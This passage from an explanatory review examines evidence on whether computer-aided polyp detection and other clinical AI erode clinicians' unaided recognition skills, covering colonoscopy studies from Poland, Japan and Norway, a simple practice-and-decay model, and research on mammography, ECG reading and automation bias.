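Nobody knows how much of this practice she needs. The amount probably varies a lot from person to person, since Macnamara and colleagues point out that an hour of practice at a complex task does not help everyone equally. In most fields, deliberate practice accounts for at most about a fifth of the differences in performance between people.

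The software's speed gives her fewer chances to find polyps herself, even if she searches conscientiously. CADe took a median of 1.2 seconds to mark a polyp, while people took 3.0 seconds to find one, so it will often draw its box before she has found the polyp. The real gap is smaller, because the participants' times include deciding and pressing a button. Four of the five polyps that took the software longest to mark were also among the five that took people longest to find without it. The polyps she has the most time to find first therefore tend to be ones she would find slowly anyway. Hard cases could be valuable practice, but if she and the software both miss one, she learns nothing from it.

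The prompts might make up for some of the lost practice. When the AI draws a box around a flat polyp that a clinician has overlooked, she immediately sees what such a polyp looks like in a real bowel, from the angle at which she missed it. This resembles perceptual training, except that trainees try to answer before they see the answer. If the box appears first, the clinician never finds out whether she would have noticed the polyp without it.

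How much a clinician learns also depends on how often the software shows her something she missed. In mammography this is rare. Nishikawa's group estimated, according to Health Imaging, that a radiologist who recognises only a third of the software's correct marks might read several thousand mammograms before finding it useful. Polyps are far more common in colonoscopy than breast cancers are in screening mammography, so CADe should show clinicians something they missed much more often.

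Clinicians who rely on prompts could also learn to mistake normal tissue for polyps. In the experiment by Troya and colleagues, participants made this mistake in a median of six videos with computer-aided detection (CADe) and four without. In practice, a pathologist's report would correct some of these errors, but only if the clinician removed the tissue and later connected the report with what she had seen.

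The clearest comparison of learning with and without AI comes from school mathematics. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no AI, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, did about 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Another group, who used a version with guardrails, improved even more during practice and did not do significantly worse on the exam. Solving equations is very different from noticing polyps, but the experiment shows that people can perform much better with AI while learning less, and that the effect depends on how the tool is designed.

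Beginners and experts may also learn different amounts from the same prompt. Greengrass draws on research into the "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps a learner with no mental model of a problem becomes redundant, or even disruptive, once she has one. A trainee who doesn't know what a flat polyp looks like could learn a lot from her first few boxes. An experienced clinician already knows, so the boxes may replace her practice without teaching her much.

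### Would people notice the loss?

Macnamara and colleagues argue that people who work with AI can lose skill without noticing, because they go on doing the job, and doing it well. A pianist who has not played for two years expects to play badly, but a surgeon whose operations keep succeeding has little reason to ask how many would have succeeded without the AI's guidance. A radiologist may not realise that she has become worse at seeing subtle abnormalities if the software regularly points them out.

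Trainees could be misled in a similar way. A good assistant may improve their results quickly, and the gap in their learning would show only when they worked without it. Macnamara and colleagues also warn of an illusion in which people believe they are considering every possibility when they are considering only those the AI has raised. For example, a clinician who has looked at every box the AI has drawn might feel she has examined the whole bowel.

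Their paper is theoretical and contains no new data. More direct evidence comes from research on generative AI. Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, summarise findings that people who relied on it more were less accurate at detecting its errors but no less confident. Knowing more about AI did not solve the problem, and one study linked such knowledge to less accurate self-assessment. Catching mistakes in a chatbot's answer differs from noticing a polyp, and people who rely heavily on AI may already have been worse at catching errors. Still, the results give no reason to think that people would notice a decline by themselves.

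When clinicians miss a polyp, they find out late, if at all. By then, they will probably not remember what was on the screen.

Statistics might reveal a decline in skill that is not apparent from individual cases. Many hospitals track each clinician's adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* calls feedback on such measures an efficient way to ensure the quality of examinations. A clinician whose ADR dropped would have a reason to practise, even if she hadn't noticed any change herself.

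To notice a decline in unaided detection, a hospital has to count examinations without computer-aided detection (CADe) separately. For example, a clinician might use CADe for 80% of her patients and have an adenoma detection rate of 35% with it and 30% without it. If her unaided rate falls to 25%, her overall rate falls only from 34% to 33%, which nobody is likely to investigate.

Separate counts would show the full fall, but it would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25% with a conventional statistical test, the hospital would need about 1,250 unaided examinations from before the fall and as many from after it. A clinician who normally works with CADe could take many years to do that many unaided. A hospital could more easily detect a decline across a whole department, but would not know which clinicians needed practice.

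### A model of practice and decay

A simple model shows how these considerations interact. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to data. Let S be a clinician's unaided skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that anyone could achieve. Each month it changes by

change in S = −dS + (1 − S) × [gu + t(1 − u)]

The first term is forgetting, which removes a fraction d of her skill. The second is learning. She does a share u of her cases unaided and learns from them at rate g, and she learns from the remaining, prompted cases at rate t. The factor (1 − S) slows her learning as she approaches the top of the scale.

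Skill stops changing when she learns as much each month as she forgets. If L stands for the part in square brackets, this happens at

long-run S = L ÷ (L + d)

Suppose d = 0.05 and g = 0.20. If she does every case unaided, L is 0.20 and her long-run skill is 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80. If she does a fifth of her cases unaided and learns nothing from prompts, L is 0.04 and her long-run skill is 0.04 ÷ 0.09 = 0.44. If she learns half as much from a prompted case as from an unaided one (t = 0.10), L is 0.12 and her long-run skill is 0.71.

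| | Long-run skill | Experienced clinician after a year (starts at 0.80) | Trainee after a year (starts at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases unaided | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| One-fifth unaided, nothing learned from prompts | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| One-fifth unaided, t = 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The result depends heavily on how much people learn from prompts. If they learn as much from a prompted case as from an unaided one, using CADe makes no difference to their skill. If they learn more, CADe improves it. With t = 0.30, for example, the clinician who does a fifth of her cases unaided would reach 0.85. The argument that prompts weaken recognition therefore holds only if t is smaller than g. This is plausible for someone who waits for the box, but no study has measured either rate for colonoscopy.

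The share of unaided cases matters more as it gets smaller. If she learns nothing from prompts, going from all cases unaided to half lowers her long-run skill from 0.80 to 0.67, and going from half to a fifth lowers it by another 0.22. Whether a case counts as unaided depends on how she searches as well as on whether the software is running. If she searches every fold before paying attention to any boxes, most of her cases may give her nearly as much practice as they would without CADe.

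Slower forgetting would also make a large difference. If perceptual learning is durable, d might be 0.01. A clinician who does a fifth of her cases unaided and learns nothing from prompts would then settle at 0.80, compared with 0.95 without prompts. This gap is less than half as large as before.

The model is heavily simplified. It treats recognition as one skill rather than a separate skill for each type of polyp. It assumes that the clinician sees a steady number of patients, and that people forget at the same rate however long they have had the skill. It also keeps the share of unaided cases fixed, although she could do more cases unaided if she noticed she was getting worse.

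Jolakoski and colleagues use a more elaborate model to study a broader question, how AI might affect people's general abilities over decades. The model tracks fluid intelligence, the ability to reason in new situations, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills gained through learning. In the model, each supports the other, and AI can strengthen or weaken the abilities and the links between them. AI's effect starts small, then rises steeply as machines become more capable relative to people.

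In one version, AI weakens people's ability to sustain their reasoning but helps them turn reasoning into knowledge. If the benefit is proportionally smaller than the harm, reasoning and knowledge both end up lower than without AI. If the benefit is between 1 and about 1.9 times as large as the harm, knowledge rises and reasoning falls. Above that, the extra knowledge supports reasoning enough for both to rise. As in the simpler model, AI can leave people better or worse off depending on untested assumptions. Jolakoski and colleagues vary the effects of AI instead of estimating them because they know of no study that has followed people's abilities over several years of sustained AI use.

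The two models differ most on whether people can recover. In Jolakoski and colleagues' model, if AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge enough, a small further increase in machine capability can remove the stable state, and both abilities then keep falling. The simpler model has no such tipping point. A clinician who has fallen towards 0.44 starts to improve as soon as she returns to doing every case unaided. With these numbers, she would close half the gap to her old level in about two and a half months, whereas the first half of the decline would have taken more than seven.

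## Colonoscopy: the most direct evidence

Three research groups have tracked how often clinicians find polyps without computer-aided detection (CADe) after working with it. A group in Poland reported a clear fall, while groups in Japan and Norway did not. All three could count only the patients in whom clinicians found something, and that number also depends on who the patients were and how long each examination lasted.

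### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres taking part in a trial of CADe. The centres introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the equipment automatically switched it on for some days and off for others, following a random schedule.

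The researchers compared colonoscopies done in roughly the three months before CADe was introduced with those done on non-AI days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the clinicians time to get used to the software. The 19 clinicians had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

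Before the software was introduced, the clinicians found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 28.4%. Afterwards, on days when they worked without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex and for differences between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), which means the odds of finding an adenoma (the number of patients with one found divided by the number without) were about 31% lower after the software was introduced.

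A commentary in the same journal called this the first real-world clinical evidence consistent with deskilling by AI, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that the result surprised Romańczyk, who partly attributed it to over-reliance on the software.

The fall was very uneven. The paper gives each centre's earlier results and its total for the two periods, so the later results follow by subtraction:

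| Centre | ADR before CADe | ADR after, on non-AI days | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Without centre 3, the rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that chance could just about explain. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the clinicians, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. Chance could also explain that gap. Budzyń and colleagues warn that most clinicians did too few examinations for their individual results to be reliable. A large change in a few clinicians' rates could have produced most of the overall fall.

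They also mention regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate in one period has probably had some luck, so its rate tends to fall in the next. This could explain why the rates at centres 1 and 3 fell furthest. It is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, because nobody chose the four centres for their high rates, and if luck alone explained the changes, centres 2 and 4 should have improved.

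The study's size is another reason to treat the six-point figure with caution. With this many patients, only a measured fall of about 4.5 points or more would have been statistically significant. If the true fall was three points, for example, the result would usually not have been significant, and would have become so only when chance exaggerated the fall.

### Other explanations

The centres randomised which days used AI, but nobody could randomise patients to the months before or after the software arrived, so anything else that changed over that winter could have lowered the detection rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations.

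On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before CADe was introduced and 1,382 from after, 734 of which used it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that this sharp increase in workload could have left doctors with less time or made them more tired.

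It is unclear how much their workload really grew. Some of the extra examinations replaced screening colonoscopies, which the study did not count. The earlier totals for the four centres are also unusually similar (197, 198, 199 and 201), so they may not include all the examinations the centres did in those months.

Patients from a waiting list may also differ from those the centres would normally have seen. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), and more of them were men (45.4% instead of 38.0%). Adenomas are less likely in younger people and more likely in men. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69, so these differences explain almost none of the fall. Unrecorded differences could still matter, since the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of the patients.

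Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some such differences probably remain. She points out that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients were randomised to non-AI days. She also doubts how far the results apply to American clinicians, whose target ADR is 35%. However, that target is for screening, and these patients were having colonoscopies for other reasons, so the low rate does not necessarily mean the clinicians did poor work.

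The clinicians found about as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per examination in the later patients as in the earlier ones (0.063 compared with 0.062). If the later patients had simply been healthier, that number should have fallen. Cancer was found in eight of the 648 later patients and six of the 795 earlier ones. Margondai and colleagues argue instead that the lack of any decline in advanced adenomas is hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. But advanced adenomas tend to be larger and easier to see, so a modest loss of skill might affect only the detection of smaller adenomas. Both arguments are weak, because the data are compatible with a rise or fall of almost half in advanced adenomas.

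Another detail is slightly better explained by a change in the patients than by a decline in the clinicians' skill. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number found was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. If the clinicians had become worse at noticing adenomas, this average should have dropped a little, because they would have missed some in patients who had several. Again, the study was too small to rule out a drop of that size.

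The results from the AI days are harder to dismiss. In those same months, clinicians who had CADe switched on found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device raised the ADR by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%.

A change in patients or working conditions would explain this well. It would lower the rate on both kinds of day, and the software would make up part of the difference on AI days. But the same pattern could arise if clinicians had started to search less carefully on all days and the software only partly made up for it. Chance is also possible, since the adjusted odds ratio for AI days compared with the earlier period was 0.80, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.02.

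Budzyń and colleagues prefer an explanation with wider consequences. In most trials of CADe, the same clinicians examine some patients with the software and others without it. If using it makes them worse at examining patients without it, the software will look more helpful than it is. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the clinicians in each trial's comparison group had used CADe.

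The study has no record of withdrawal time, the time a clinician spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the tube back. Shorter inspections could easily lower the ADR. If the clinicians did hurry, it may have been because their lists were longer, which would not be an effect of the software, or because they had become used to its help, which would be part of the effect the researchers were looking for. Withdrawal times would show whether the clinicians had spent less time looking, but would not fully separate these two explanations.

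### Forgetting or inattention?

Even if CADe did cause the fall, three months is a short time to forget a skill built over decades, especially as the clinicians still did almost half of the later examinations in the study without the software. In the earlier model of practice and decay, an experienced clinician who did that share of her cases unaided, and learned nothing from the rest, would lose about 7% of her skill in three months. The ADR in Poland fell by 21%. For skill to fall that much, forgetting would have to be more than twice as fast as the model assumes, although the model's numbers are invented and a detection rate is not the same as skill.

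Osmani also asked whether such experienced clinicians could really lose skill this quickly, or whether they had only changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues defend their study design with a similar argument: the clinicians' skills were unlikely to change much over a few months, so a general drift in performance should not have distorted the comparison. If so, forgetting is also a less likely explanation for the result.

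The researchers suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite the experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when CADe was on. Their explanation requires that change to persist once the software is off, which the experiment did not test. The clinicians in Poland also knew which days were AI days, so they may have behaved differently on the other days for reasons unrelated to habit.

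Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change more favourably in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They call it "skill reallocation". Once a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to others. A clinician with CADe might scan each frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole bowel wall and to judge which growths matter. They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is absent or wrong.

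The Polish data cannot show whether this happened, because the researchers did not measure how much of the bowel wall the clinicians exposed. Better exposure should also have helped the clinicians find more adenomas on non-AI days, so if they did redirect their attention, that gain must have been smaller than the loss from scanning less closely.

In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that clinicians who use CADe will look for the software's marks instead of polyps. They are particularly concerned about serrated polyps, which can also lead to cancer and which CADe may do little to help find. The study's detection rate excluded most of them. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss could be larger for these polyps, because finding them takes more mental effort, but say this still needs testing. They describe their study as hypothesis-generating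 and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

Forgetting and inattention would both count as a loss of unaided recognition, provided the software caused them. But clinicians who have become less attentive might recover within days if someone showed them their results, while those who have forgotten what flat polyps look like would need to practise.

### Two studies that found no fall

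*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) follows clinicians at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed CADe in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. After excluding novices' examinations and several groups of patients, the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

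They classed clinicians as high detectors if their ADR had been at least 25% before the software arrived, and as low detectors otherwise. They then kept a running score of adenoma detection over successive examinations, so that a lasting change in performance would appear as a change in the slope of a graph. Neither group declined in rooms without CADe. High detectors improved faster over time, and low detectors showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, called the result a reassuring signal.

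This result is reassuring up to a point. Regression to the mean should have lowered the high detectors' rates, yet they improved. But the study had no comparison group of clinicians who never used CADe. Over three years, clinicians gain experience and may receive feedback or better equipment, any of which could have hidden a loss of skill. The high detectors might have improved even more without the software.

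*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that clinicians in that study who worked without CADe found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that CADe may distract clinicians from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. That would be a problem with using the software rather than a loss of unaided skill. However, clinicians rarely overlook an invasive cancer, so such a large difference may mean that the patients in rooms with and without CADe were less alike than the matching suggested.

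Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a prospective trial at three Norwegian outpatient clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Each of 13 clinicians did a series of colonoscopies without CADe, then a series with it, then another without it. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven were less experienced, with between 100 and 1,000. Together they examined 5,013 patients.

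Instead of the ADR, the trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the clinician found at least one polyp she judged to be 5 mm or larger. The Norwegian quality registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory result.

| | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe | Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
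| Less experienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

These odds ratios adjust for differences between clinicians but not between patients. This is a weakness because how often clinicians find polyps depends heavily on the reason for the examination. In the first two series, they found polyps of this size in 56% of patients under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, but in 30% of those with symptoms.

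Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. For the experienced group, though, the data cannot exclude a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. A rate of 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.283 ÷ 0.717, or 0.395. Multiplying this by 0.76, the lower end of the interval, gives odds of 0.30, or a rate of about 23%.

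The two studies may be compatible. Their odds ratios were 0.69 and 0.93, and if CADe had the same effect in both places, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. They also measured different outcomes, since the Polish ADR includes adenomas of any size and the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm. If clinicians had become worse at noticing only very small polyps, the ADR would fall but advanced adenomas and the Norwegian measure would hardly change, which fits the results from both countries. Very small polyps rarely become cancer, so such a loss might do little harm, but it could be an early sign that clinicians were looking less carefully.

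Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that when researchers measured unaided work, the clinicians in Poland were still using CADe on other days, whereas those in Norway had stopped using it. Any loss might therefore disappear once people work without the software. The Norwegian trial could easily have missed a temporary loss. For the experienced group, the average examination in the last series took place about four months after the average one with CADe, so a few bad weeks at the start would barely have affected the total.

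The Japanese results don't fit this explanation very well. Clinicians there also used CADe for only some patients, yet their unaided detection showed no apparent decline over three years. Using the software on some patients evidently doesn't always reduce unaided detection in others by itself.

The experienced Norwegians may also have depended little on CADe. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. If they largely ignored its boxes, we can learn little from their results about clinicians who rely on CADe.

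The less experienced group found more polyps while CADe was on. Their later unaided rate of 36.3% mostly reflects a change in who did the examinations, rather than a lasting gain. The three clinicians with the lowest initial rates did 299 of the 678 examinations in the first series and only 56 of the 476 in the last. If every clinician's rate had stayed the same, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

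These clinicians performed better with the software, then returned to roughly where they had started. That is disappointing if they were supposed to learn from the boxes what to look for. By the last series, they had about 17 months' more experience than in the first, and might have improved even without CADe. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, so perhaps these clinicians had little left to gain. The trial had no similar group who never used CADe, so it cannot show whether the software held them back.

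| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 19 experienced | High and low detectors, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Use of CADe during the later unaided work | On other days | In other rooms | None |
| Outcome | Any adenoma | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | No clear change |
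| Main weakness | Patients and workload changed at the same time | No group without CADe to show what three years of experience would do | Too small to exclude a fall of about five points |

### Studies of clinicians using the software

Much more research has examined how clinicians perform while CADe is on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. The clinicians were still in training in four of the trials, and in the fifth they worked independently but had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies. Across the five trials, clinicians found adenomas in 46.2% of patients with CADe and 38.2% without it. After weighting the trials, Altal and colleagues estimated that CADe raised the detection rate by 17%, with an interval from 7%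 to 29%.

The benefit may lie mostly in smaller or less dangerous growths. CADe made no detectable difference to finding advanced adenomas, but the trials recorded too few of them to rule out a benefit or a harm. In one of the trials, trainees also removed tissue that turned out to be harmless from more patients with CADe (52.1%) than without it (35.0%).

None of the five trials tested the trainees afterwards without CADe. Altal and colleagues therefore say that the trials provide evidence that CADe helps trainees perform better, but not that it trains them to become better. They also cite a study in which trainees' detection rates predicted their performance after training, with little improvement once they had qualified. If that is typical, a trainee who reaches a good rate only because of CADe may not later develop the skill to reach it unaided.

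The largest study took place at US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that 42 randomly selected facilities received CADe devices and 97 others served as controls. The researchers compared more than 334,000 colonoscopies from before and after the devices arrived. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Having the devices available raised the odds of finding an adenoma by 22%, and the benefit did not vary with how long ago a clinician had qualified.

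Unlike the Polish study, this one has a comparison group that went through the same months without CADe. But it reports how clinicians performed with the devices available, so it doesn't show whether their unaided skill improved, stayed the same or declined. Calafiore reports that an accompanying editorial warned that CADe might become a crutch for trainees and hide a lack of skill until they have to work without it. The same design could test this if the hospitals also recorded which examinations clinicians did with the device off, and why, since they might switch it off mainly for certain patients.

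How much clinicians rely on the software varies a good deal. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 Canadian clinicians who had used CADe and describes three ways of working with it: treating a box as the first sign of a polyp and responding at once, searching for polyps themselves with the software as a safety net, and ignoring it or turning it off. Nobody in the study left detection entirely to the software.

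Clinicians early in their careers tended to rely on CADe most and often responded to every box. Those in mid-career usually searched first and learned to ignore false alarms. Most of those late in their careers found the boxes distracting and stopped using the software, although some tried it again every few months. The interviews did not measure anyone's unaided skill, and they included so few people that the differences between career stages are tentative. But the differences suggest that how long a clinic has had CADe is a poor measure of how much its clinicians depend on it.

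They also make the Polish result more puzzling. The clinicians there had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so they resemble the Canadians who trusted CADe least and should have been among the least likely to become dependent on it. Perhaps automatic activation made a difference, since the trial schedule kept the software running on AI days whether or not they found it useful. They could still have ignored its boxes, but Budzyń and colleagues did not record how often they did.

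## Scans, heart tracings and other clinical readings

Outside colonoscopy, researchers have mostly measured how well clinicians perform while using AI, or asked them how they think it will affect their skills. Neither method can show that people have become worse at recognising problems unaided. That requires testing them without the AI after they have worked with it. The clearest tests of this kind used students and online volunteers instead of clinicians.

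### Reading scans with AI

AI tends to help less experienced readers most. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, junior residents (doctors training in radiology) identified 56.9% of breast cancers without AI and 61.6% with it. Senior residents improved from 55.4% to 64.1%. Consultants improved only from 68.5% to 70.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No group raised more false alarms with AI, so the residents were using it to tell cancer from healthy tissue more accurately, not just reporting cancer more readily.

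*Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* reports a similar pattern for brain scans. The AI predicted whether malformed blood vessels had caused a bleed. Every group of doctors did better with it, but trainees and doctors from outside radiology improved the most, reaching roughly the level of specialists working alone.

As in the trials of trainees using CADe, these gains do not show whether anyone's unaided skill improved or declined.

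*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) replicated an earlier finding with professional radiologists who read chest X-rays. Besides experience, the benefit they got from AI also depended on their ability and on how well calibrated their beliefs were, meaning roughly how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. A radiologist who lost skill without noticing would become less able and more overconfident, so the loss could affect how well she works with AI as well as without it.

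When the AI is wrong, clinicians can do worse with it than they would alone. AuntMinnie's news report *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues showed 572 clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states descriptions of nine hospital patients. Systematically biased AI made their diagnoses less accurate. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) summarises a similar experiment on mental health emergencies. Biased advice from an algorithm strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts chose to respond, while people who received no advice showed no such bias. But in both experiments people had the advice in front of them when they decided, so their errors show automation bias and are weak evidence of what they could still do unaided.

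Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, studied how AI affected eight radiology residents in Italy, four in their first year and four in their third. The residents scored lung damage on chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, giving each of six regions 0 to 3 points, for a total of up to 18. Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores always on the screen. Five qualified radiologists had already agreed on the correct scores.

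The residents asked for the AI's help with 70% of the X-rays when they had the choice. Their errors were significantly smaller with AI, and they agreed with one another more closely. The intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.67 without AI, 0.79 with AI on request and 0.81 with AI always on. Easier images do not explain the improvement, because the five qualified radiologists had made slightly larger errors on the two sets that the residents scored with AI.

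Savardi and colleagues assessed the risk of deskilling by looking at how residents scored X-rays when the AI was wrong. They treated an error of more than two points in the total score as unacceptable. When the AI was out by two to three points, the residents' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. Beyond three points, the residents' errors levelled off at an average of 2.88 points when the AI was available on request and 2.75 when it was always on. The residents seem to have resisted the AI's gross mistakes but not its moderate ones. This is uncertain because an X-ray that the AI scores wrongly may also be hard for people to score, and no resident scored the same images without AI.

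The study therefore measured automation bias, not lasting changes in skill. To measure those, it would have needed another test without AI at the end. Scans suit such a test much better than colonoscopy, because experts can establish the right answers beforehand and every reader can look at the same images.

A trial described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review of AI-supported teaching, came closer to measuring what residents learn. Twelve residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, those who had studied alone scored 38 on average, those who had used computer-aided diagnosis software scored 52, and those taught by an expert scored 54. If they took the final test without the software, it had taught them almost as much as the expert had, at least in the short term. If they could still use it, the result shows only that it helped them answer.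 With so few people in each group, the similar scores for software and expert teaching could also be due to chance.

### Heart tracings

Computers have helped doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, since the 1950s, and modern ECG machines routinely suggest a diagnosis. If relying on such suggestions weakens the ability to recognise problems unaided, the effect has had more time to develop among doctors who read ECGs than among most other groups.

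However, the suggestions are often wrong. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared the automatic readings for 526 patients with the researchers' own analysis and found errors in more than a third. Some readings missed a problem, some reported one that was not there, and some did both.

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 UK clinicians, most of whom did not trust computerised readings of heart tracings. One called the readings "wildly inaccurate". Others said they had been taught to ignore them, and a few used them only to check their own interpretation. But even a distrusted reading can be hard to ignore. One clinician was terrified when the machine reported a serious type of heart attack and nothing on the tracing seemed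 to show it.

Distrust may have protected these clinicians' skills. A doctor who ignores the suggested diagnosis has to interpret the tracing herself, so she gets nearly as much practice as she would without the software. The long history of computer-read ECGs is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if doctors trusted the software.

The clinicians in these interviews expected to trust newer AI more. Most said they would not need to know how it reached its answers as long as it was accurate. Some feared that doctors would then stop practising interpretation, and that those who trained with AI from the start would lose certain skills. One was willing to accept this, saying that medicine always loses skills as technology develops. These are opinions about the future, and the researchers did not test how well anyone could read an ECG.

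Doctors do not catch all the errors that ECG software makes. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom the software had diagnosed with one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of those errors uncorrected, and 12 patients were inappropriately treated with anticoagulants, drugs that reduce blood clotting.

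These were errors of commission. *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) lists ECG reading among the areas where researchers have reported automation bias. The Swedish doctors might have misread the same tracings without the software, or they might have read them correctly if it had not suggested otherwise. In either case, we would not know whether years of suggested diagnoses had made them worse at reading ECGs. The study also includes only patients for whom the software reported a problem, so it cannot show how often doctors missed a disorder because the software had missed it.

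*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) examined the changes physicians made to automated reports on 159,630 ECGs from 2011 to 2023. Even a set of records this large could show whether physicians change fewer reports than they used to, but not why. The software might have improved, or the physicians might be checking it less carefully.

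A hospital could run a simple, direct test of unaided reading by hiding the machine's suggestions on tracings with confirmed diagnoses, then comparing the accuracy of doctors who normally see such suggestions with that of similar doctors who do not.

### Errors that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute tested whether people who had worked with a biased AI would go on to make its mistakes after it was taken away. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. A patient had the disease if dark cells outnumbered light ones. (For half the participants, it was the other way round.) A label above each image gave the AI's suggestion, which was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light, and right for every other type of sample.

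In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, 10 of them of a type the AI got wrong. Students with AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those 10, compared with 0.7 for students without it, which is another example of automation bias. The second experiment, with 199 online volunteers, added 25 samples that everyone classified without AI. Participants who had previously worked with the AI still misclassified 18% of the samples of the type it got wrong, compared with 5% for those who had never seen its suggestions. In the third, 197 volunteers classified 40 samples with AI and 40 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

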